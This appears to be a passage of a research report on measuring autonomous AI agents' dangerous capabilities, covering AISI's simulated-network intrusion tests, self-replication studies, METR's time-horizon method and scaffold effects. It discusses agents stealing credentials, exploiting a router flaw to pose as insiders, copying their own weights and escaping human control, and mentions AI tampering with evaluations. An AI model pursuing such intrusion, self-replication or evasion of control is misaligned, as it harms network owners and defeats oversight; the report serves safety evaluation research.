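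Despite these limits, the study means that a developer can no longer base a safety argument on the claim that agents as capable as Opus 4.6 cannot combine intrusion and installation in one operation, at least against undefended machines. The developer would have to argue instead that the agents cannot complete a step the study left out, such as obtaining secret weights or surviving attempts to remove the copy.

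### From single security challenges to simulated networks

Breaking into one weak machine is much easier than taking over a company's network, where an intruder usually has to move through many machines. AISI tests narrow security skills mostly with "capture the flag" challenges, in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The hardest challenges would normally require a human with more than ten years of experience. To test full network attacks, AISI builds simulated networks known as cyber ranges.

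AISI's first published results from such a network, in its trends report, cover the first three of nine flags and still score each flag in isolation. Models were getting better at the easiest flag but rarely obtained the next two. These were component tests set inside a network, since no agent had to get from one flag to the next to receive credit.

The Last Ones, a later network of about 20 machines, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without any passwords and has to steal them, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model was the first to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

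Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It completed all 32 in three of its ten runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of its lead therefore came from the three complete runs.

The same model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes industrial equipment. AISI cautions that this does not show that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. Evaluators learn little from a whole-task test about abilities needed after the point of failure. To test the model on industrial equipment, they would have had to start it at that stage, which would have turned the exercise into a component test.

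AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed both networks within weeks. The table below gives the number of complete runs on each.

| Network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
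| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### A hardened network

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls and that AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it and that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

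Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The agent starts on its own machine, connected to the network but without any of the company's passwords. It has to obtain the stored password data of the main administrator account in the research division. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI gave the models only this objective. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier networks.

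GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Luck alone can't explain twelve successes in 12 runs, but they don't prove that an agent never fails, since one with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of such a streak.

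Several conditions helped the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. The network had automatic protection software on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for an attack or responding to one. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the newest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment found in most companies. (The last of these could make a real network easier to attack.)

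The most awkward problem was a mistake in the network's router. AISI had intended the agents to take over some outward-facing machines before they could reach the protected systems inside. Zorz explains that the mistake let an agent skip that stage by making its connections look as if they came from inside the network. The results are strong evidence that the models can defeat the internal defences when nobody responds, but they don't show whether the models could have got past the outer ones.

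### Whether single-challenge scores predicted the network results

Single-challenge scores and network results have risen together, so the scores had some predictive value, but they were poor at predicting which models would complete a network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's scores on expert-level challenges as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. Despite its score, GPT-5.4 did not complete The Last Ones in any of ten runs.

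GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the challenges but completed the network in 2 of 10 runs, against Mythos Preview's 3. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) also reported this result. The reversal should be disregarded because the models differed by less than three percentage points on the challenges and by one run on the network, and GPT-5.5 had three completions in AISI's later figures.

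A comparison of open and closed models provides better evidence. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a network test. DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell further, matching Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but getting less far through the network than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model. AISI allowed far more computing per attempt on the network than on a narrow task, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because the open models still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit on the narrow tasks.

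AISI treats the network comparison as the weaker evidence because it has only a few networks but many narrow tasks. The comparison also doesn't show why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stopped making progress, which might mean that it lacked the skill for the next step or that it could no longer keep a long operation organised. Testing GLM-5.2 on step 12 alone would help distinguish these explanations. The open models are also cheaper to run. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra attempts would not help much if V4-Pro failed at the same step every time.

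The clearest failure of prediction involves GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the models that AISI ran on Zero Energy. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared the two on both single challenges and full scenarios in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The table gives their average success rates on the single challenges.

| Kind of single challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
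|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The scores on single challenges are fairly close, so anyone judging by those alone would have expected a modest improvement. Irregular found larger differences on the full scenarios, one of which GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to solve. The newer model succeeded in every Zero Energy run that finished, and the older model never succeeded.

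Part of the reason is that two of the three kinds of challenge had become too easy. When a model already scores 94%, its successor can gain at most six points. AISI has had the same problem. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow suite, even though AISI had deliberately limited their computing. The scores on evading detection suggest that this is not the whole explanation. They had plenty of room to rise and hardly moved, yet GPT-6 Astra got through a network with protective software on which GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Astra may have been better at investigating an unfamiliar system over many hours, which none of the three kinds of challenge measures directly.

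In all these results, the models that completed a network had also done very well on single challenges. Evaluators could thus reasonably take a low score as a sign that a model would not complete a network, but a high score did not show that it would.

### Where a test begins and stops

Developers and journalists often call a whole-task test "end to end", but the test's designers decide where the task starts and finishes, and those points differ among the tests in this section.

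| Test | What the agent starts with | When the test stops | Some of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Access to the target machine | The copy answers queries | Obtaining a machine, keeping the copy running |
| Air and colleagues | The address of a weak machine with suitable chips | The copy answers queries | Finding targets, paying for anything, surviving removal |
| The Last Ones | A position inside the network but no passwords | The agent reaches the database | Getting in from outside, evading defenders |
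| Zero Energy | A connection to the network and, by mistake, a way to pose as an insider | The agent has the administrator's password data | Outer defences, evading people who respond |

Moving the start or finish of a test can greatly change agents' scores, and can also change their ranking. In the Palisade study, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 33% of runs. It succeeded in 57% of the runs in which it gained control of the target, so it would probably have scored about that much if the researchers had granted access at the start, as Pan and colleagues did. Opus 4.5 scored 16%, but it would have scored 86% if the test had stopped when the weights arrived on the new machine. That would have put it well ahead of Qwen3.6-27B instead of well behind.

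No single choice of start and end points suits every test, because the right start depends on what someone else might provide. Air and colleagues distinguish between people who deliberately release a self-copying agent and an agent that spreads on its own initiative. A criminal could choose an open model, rent the first machine and supply a list of targets, so a test that begins with all of these is fair. An agent acting alone inside its developer's company would have none of that help, so its test should begin on the company's servers, with the weights behind the company's real protections. For the same reason, the router mistake in Zero Energy matters less to a company worried about an attacker who is already inside than to one that relies on its outer defences.

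When the task counts as complete depends on the harm in question. An intruder who has obtained the administrator's password data has nearly succeeded if the goal is to copy research files, but has hardly begun if the goal is to stay hidden for a year. Similarly, if an agent's copy of itself runs for an hour, that could be long enough to attack another machine but not to escape human control for good.

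The conditions of a test matter as much as its start and end points. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to attacks on fully hardened targets, but the same model compromised AISI's hardened network in every run that finished. The two findings are compatible because "hardened" can describe many different sets of defences and AISI's network had an unintended opening. But if a policy referred only to success against "a hardened network, end to end", it would be unclear whether GPT-6 Astra had met the condition.

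Evaluators can reduce this ambiguity by publishing counts for each stage, as Air and colleagues did. A reader who thinks the test should have started with access to the machine, or stopped earlier, can then estimate the score for that version. The counts don't cover anything before the test began or after it ended, so readers can't learn from the Palisade runs whether Claude could steal its own weights or how long a copy would have lasted.

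## One general measure of autonomous ability

Each whole-task test covers one dangerous act, so evaluators need a new test for every act they worry about. METR has tried a more general approach, which gives agents ordinary computer tasks of increasing length and finds the length at which they start to fail. It treats the result as evidence about dangerous tasks the agents have not attempted. Evaluators would give the coding agent programming and research jobs that take a human from a few minutes to several days, then infer whether it could set up a running copy of itself.

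### Why METR wanted a general score

METR's 2023 tests concerned replication, but the example protocol it published in 2024 covers any AI system that could carry out substantial harmful tasks by itself. METR was unsure how such systems might cause harm and which abilities they would need, so it had no reliable list of components to test. Legal and ethical restrictions also limited realistic tests of dangerous acts. METR wanted an evaluation that a small team could finish in about a month for a few million dollars. It also wanted a continuous score, so that developers could see how far a model was below a danger point and forecast when its successors might reach it.

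The tasks ranged from small debugging problems to replicating machine-learning papers. A few resembled crimes, such as building a phishing site or writing a worm to take over a network. In its notes on the collection, METR said the tasks measured something like the ability to do professional-level engineering and research. It listed their loose connection to particular threats as a weakness.

To turn the results into one number, the protocol sorted tasks into seven levels by how long a human would need. Level 0 held tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks of 4 to 16 minutes, and so on up to 256 hours. Evaluators added the agent's average success rates at the seven levels to get L, then converted L into a length of 4^L minutes. An agent that scored 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and nothing on the last two had an L of 3.34, or about 103 minutes.

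METR thought that a developer whose model scored below one hour on this scale was unlikely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe by keeping, using or releasing the model, or by scaling it up fourfold. This inability argument is based on the model's general skill rather than a missing component. METR gave no comparable assurance for higher scores, and expected that a developer whose model crossed a threshold would often need to pause and build more targeted tests.

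In August 2024, METR published an update explaining why it did not rely only on tests for specific threats. That November, it analyzed rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves and operate outside anyone's control, and gave a separate replication threshold lower priority. The protocol had already suggested that agents doing AI research by themselves might be a greater concern than agents maintaining their own hardware.

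METR's work has since broadened. Its *Progress Report* (2025) lists three lines of work: overall risk assessment, capabilities and the monitoring of AI behaviour. By early 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR was also exploring tests of propensity and of whether AI systems can tamper with evaluations. It now reviews whole companies too, as in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR still produces a general score, the time horizon, but computes it differently from the 2024 version.

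### From human times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the current method, which measures an agent's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts by paying skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no usable human time, it estimates the length.

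The agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR (2026) explains how it fits a logistic curve to these results. The formula is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task. The fit chooses the two values, h and β, that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable. Some tasks are variations on each other, so a task from a family of n counts only 1/√n as much as a task with no relatives.

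To find the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, solve the formula for t:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50%, the term in brackets equals 1, so the horizon is simply h. At 80%, the term is 1/4, so the horizon also depends on β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if β is 1, but only 12 minutes if β is 0.6.

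Failures on very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% time horizon. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but it fell to 9 hours when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The same change to the data almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

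### The suite runs out of hard tasks

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. With the new collection, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

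The agents improved faster than METR could add tasks, and by February METR judged that even the larger collection had few tasks left that were hard enough to test them. The table shows how the ranges of the estimates widened for the most capable agents.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
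| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and does not take the central figure literally. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks were in the 16-hour range when METR tested Mythos Preview. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

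The estimates also depend on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. METR examined several of these choices in March 2026, and ErnestScribbler (2026) examined another that November in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Leave out tasks that are public | Usually 5–10% either way, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
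| Fit another plausible curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Take account of failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

The last two corrections have opposite effects, and neither is clearly more important. An error in estimating the longest tasks can make them look longer than they are, but ignoring the people who gave up makes difficult tasks look shorter. The growth rate is much more reliable. It changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, although it might be different if METR had used stronger people for harder tasks, which the data could not rule out.

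METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold a year. Most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so "a working week" is approximate.

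A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a developer sets a safety margin of a tenfold increase, that margin is much thinner at the low end of the scale.

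### What a two-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. People often misread it as the time an agent can work unattended, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR also bases its comparison on professionals who know their field but are new to the project. Someone who had worked with the same code for years might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

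An agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed reliably at some two-hour tasks and fail reliably at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. This matters for replication because keeping a copy running for a year might mostly involve short, unrelated repairs. An agent with a horizon of a few hours could conceivably do that if it were very reliable at each repair. The relevant figure would be a 99% horizon, which METR does not publish because measuring it would take many more short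 tasks, and a few broken ones could greatly change the result.

The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

### The inference from ordinary tasks to dangerous ones

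A developer could use a time horizon to argue that the coding agent cannot replicate as follows.

1. Replication without human help requires the same general skills as long, ordinary computer tasks, such as planning, using tools and recovering from errors.
2. An agent that is poor at ordinary tasks will also be poor at other tasks that need these skills.
3. The coding agent fails at ordinary tasks much shorter than replication.
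4. So it cannot replicate without human help.

Ordinary tasks are inexpensive and safe, which are good reasons to use this argument but do not make its conclusion more likely to be true. An agent that fails to debug a program harms nobody, whereas agents in one of AISI's cybersecurity challenges acted against real people and organisations. Evaluators can also reuse the same tasks for many threats.

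The first premise has some direct support. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often seemed to know how to do each step but had trouble stringing many steps together. If that is also the main obstacle to replication, ordinary long tasks should reveal it. METR's 2024 protocol made a similar point about reliability. Most of its tasks were routine ones that an agent would need to do dependably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. An agent that succeeded at only 10% of them would be extremely unlikely to complete dozens in a row.

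METR acknowledged that the premise does not cover every danger. The protocol would miss a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but bad at using a computer, or one that is ignorant of software engineering but excellent at everything else. METR decided to build the general tests first because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be quite general. It wanted other evaluators to cover the exceptions.

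The premise is probably strongest for intrusion and installation. Like METR's ordinary tasks, they involve writing commands, reading error messages and trying again, and the agent soon finds out whether something has worked. The premise is weaker for hiding from investigators or winning a stranger's trust, where an agent may not learn of a mistake for weeks and may get no second chance.

### Whether agents rank alike

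Even if every agent were worse at replication than at programming, the general measure would still work as long as the agents better at programming were also better at replication. Evaluators could then use a few replication tests to learn how the programming and replication scales correspond.

Statistical studies of benchmarks give this premise some support. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores among a large set of language models. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained the results better than one.

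Both studies used question-and-answer tests of older models, with no tools and no long chains of action. They also mixed weak and strong models, which makes a single factor appear to explain more of the variation in scores. If researchers tested a group of toddlers and adults on reading, arithmetic and cooking, one factor would explain nearly all the variation, because the adults would do better at everything. But the researchers couldn't use that factor to tell which of two adults was the better cook. Developers and evaluators usually need to make that second kind of comparison, because they compare a new model with others almost as capable.

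Closely matched models can rank very differently, even on two stages of one operation. When the eight models that Air and colleagues tested are ranked by success at intrusion and by success at making working copies, the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This does not show that better intruders are worse at copying, because only eight models were tested, five of them gained control in at least 94% of runs, and the open and closed models worked differently.

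METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other domains, including self-driving and operating a computer's graphical interface. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

A single measure could still work when an agent's horizons differ between kinds of task, as long as the ratio between them is stable. If an agent's horizon for managing bank accounts were always a tenth of its horizon for programming, an evaluator could divide by ten. This fails if the ratio differs from agent to agent or changes over time, and there are signs that it does change over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had deliberately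 trained models in these areas, where a computer can easily check the answer, and Epoch warned that progress elsewhere might not have sped up as much.

METR's November 2026 update tested this directly with tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at such work. On the design task, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to say whether models' judgment is catching up with their programming.

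Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI performance on tests and on real work is widening. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff used AI. In this comparison, the 80% horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. The extrapolations were about 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long, and the gap has roughly tripled since June.

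The comparison is indirect because Naam derived the longer figures from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, not from METR measurements of these models. Some of the jobs that employees gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, such errors would have to be enormous to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. An agent's programming horizon therefore may not predict how it would cope with an unfamiliar bank or a suspicious administrator.

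The gap also does not mean the agents are safe. Real work at OpenAI and Google includes many goals that are hard to specify, but "obtain the administrator's password data" is easy to specify and check. GPT-6 Astra achieved that goal in every completed run on AISI's hardened network.

### Two agents with the same horizon

Suppose evaluators build a set of equally weighted tasks, with four tasks of each length, one for each of the four parts of replication. The even agent succeeds in half its attempts at each two-hour task. The uneven agent succeeds in two-thirds of its attempts at three of the two-hour tasks but always fails at the fourth, which is obtaining a machine. Both average 50% on two-hour tasks, and suppose their averages also match at every other length.

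The logistic fit gives both agents the same horizon and slope because, for tasks of equal length and weight, it depends only on the average success rate, not on which tasks the agent failed.

Suppose that a real replication attempt consists of the four two-hour parts, that success at each part is independent of success at the others, and that the agents do as well in the full attempt as in the tests.

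| Situation | Even agent | Uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must do all four parts | 0.5⁴, about 6% | 0% |
| Someone else supplies the machine | 0.5³, about 13% | (2/3)³, about 30% |

The uneven agent is harmless in this respect when it works alone, but more than twice as dangerous as the even agent if somebody lends it a server. A developer who looked only at the agents' horizons would treat them alike. A component test would detect the difference, and the developer could then judge how likely someone was to supply the missing part.

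The collection might contain no tasks on obtaining a machine. The uneven agent would then have the longer horizon, even though it could not replicate alone. METR's collection consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so it too might provide little evidence of whether an agent could pass a bank's identity check.

METR's 2024 protocol included a safeguard against the most obviously misleading scores. One of its hypothetical agents did fairly poorly on tasks lasting a few minutes but succeeded at 20% of month-long ones, and METR advised evaluators to assume that its score of 2.8 hours was misleading. This check compares results at different task lengths, so it would not catch the uneven agent, whose averages look normal at every length. The protocol also proposed giving each agent separate scores for different risk-related abilities, such as social engineering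 and software development. This is a better remedy, but it would require many more tasks and a way to decide how much each one reveals about each ability.

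## How scaffolds, tools and teams of agents change the rating

Every agent's score comes from a model running in a scaffold, and changing the scaffold can change the score a great deal. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that compares agents across many tests, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce results from scientific papers using the papers' code and data. About a week later, researcher Nicholas Carlini showed the HAL team that the same model scored 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. After the team corrected grading errors and dropped an impossible task, that score rose to 95%.

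### Whether an ability belongs to the model or the agent

Opus 4.5 scored higher with Claude Code than with HAL's scaffold, CORE-Agent, but an older model did worse with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent therefore may not simply have held back an ability that Opus 4.5 already had. The table gives the scores from *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* before the grading corrections.

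| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | About 42% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 is the best of the four models in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. The HAL team was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

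To say that a model can reproduce papers means that it can do so in at least one scaffold. A developer needs to examine that claim before publishing the model's weights, because anyone could then build such a scaffold. A company that uses one coding agent in one scaffold can assess only what that agent can do.

### One model in several scaffolds

Researchers have known for years that the software around a model can improve its results. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that some "post-training enhancements" improved results as much as 10 to 100 times more training compute would, according to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues. SWE-agent, a scaffold with a command interface designed for models that edit code, followed in 2024. Newer studies test the same model with different scaffolds and find differences ranging from zero to more than 40 percentage points.

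METR (2026) checked whether its own simple scaffolds were producing time horizons that were too short. It compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a plain loop of acting and reading the result. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code, with GPT-5 in Triframe, where some copies of the model advise, others propose actions and others rate the proposals. Neither product did significantly better. When METR resampled its data many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Companies build these products for use with a person present, and GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help even though there was no user.

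*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found small differences between scaffolds. Three models with downloadable weights were run on 642 programming tasks. One scaffold offered only a command line and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files, without the time limit. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6% in the three scaffolds and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%, but Inkling ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the choice of task.

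Some gaps between scaffolds are much larger. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a corrected version of CORE-Bench with 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex, while Opus 4.6 scored higher in CORE-Agent (100%) than in Claude Code (92%). Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code. Its gap had been 36 points before the correction, so faulty tasks may have caused part of that difference.

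*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require searching the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst, or 14 points higher if runs that hit a software fault count as failures. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. The baseline scaffold gave agents a web browser, while the other two gave them a search tool, so the tools may explain some of the gap between scaffolds.

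Gundlach and colleagues concluded from HAL's data that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, which seems to contradict the 0.3% in the programming study. But the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the cost of each run, which removes some of the advantage of expensive models, and HAL's scaffolds differ far more than the programming study's three general scaffolds do. HAL's data are also incomplete. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because agents are expensive to evaluate. In the programming study, two of the models scored above 95% everywhere, so a better scaffold could raise their scores only slightly.

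Together, these studies suggest that a few competent, general scaffolds usually give similar scores and the very large gaps come mostly from bad pairings of model and scaffold. An evaluator who tries only one scaffold can't tell whether the pairing is bad.

Scaffolds that give a model similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's scores differed by at most 8 points across scaffolds, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. This ratio is approximate because the scaffolds count tokens somewhat differently. The gap still matters for risk, because someone with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheaper scaffold.

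### Larger budgets

An agent might also do better with more tokens or more time. METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt in Claude Code and noticed that its score was still rising near the limit. When METR raised the budget to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed.

Other results also show small gains from more reasoning or time. In Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues' *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which covers 21,730 agent runs, asking a model to reason more before acting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. (For Anthropic's models, the higher setting allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, which is little by current standards.) In the programming study, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's attempts reached the 50-minute limit, but 65 had already produced a correct solution, so more time could have helped on at most 13 of the 642 tasks, or 2%. Failed attempts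 typically used 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as successful ones, so a larger budget may mostly make failed attempts longer.

An agent needs a scaffold that can use a large budget, so these results don't show that large budgets are harmless. *WybeCoder* (2026) tests whether extra calls to GPT-5 are better used to continue an attempt at writing a program with a proof of correctness or to start a separate attempt. For an agent that worked in sequence, starting a second attempt became better after about 22 calls. For a team of agents that divided the problem into subgoals and shared their progress, continuing was better up to about 1,200 calls. A test that raises the budget only for the sequential agent could therefore find no benefit and miss a large one for the team.

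### Correct tool calls and finished work

Tool use is an especially clear example of how a component's score can differ from the whole agent's score. A tool call is the message in which a model names a tool and gives its inputs. Evaluators can score each call by checking whether the model chose the right tool and inputs, or they can let the agent finish its work and check the result.

Agents often complete tasks despite failed tool calls. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every run included at least one failed call, even when the agent succeeded. Agents that corrected a failed call or a missed instruction during a run were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. Nadgir and colleagues found no correlation between the number of command-line errors agents made and their success at the task, although agents reported less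 confidence after more errors.

Valid tool calls don't guarantee a correct result either. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.4 ran the analysis, computed all four candidate values and then reported the wrong one. Kapoor and colleagues describe agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. The booking system would accept such a call, and a test that checked only the call's format would pass it.

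A scaffold can also lead an agent to rely on a tool too much. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, models often read answers off a picture of a graph. GPT-5.4 did this in 56% of cases with CORE-Agent but in only 1% with Codex. Reading the graph worked 93% of the time when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. The cases where the agent gave up on the code and read the graph instead account for most of CORE-Agent's disadvantage. Testing GPT-5.4's ability to read graphs separately would not have shown how much the scaffold changed its use of that ability.

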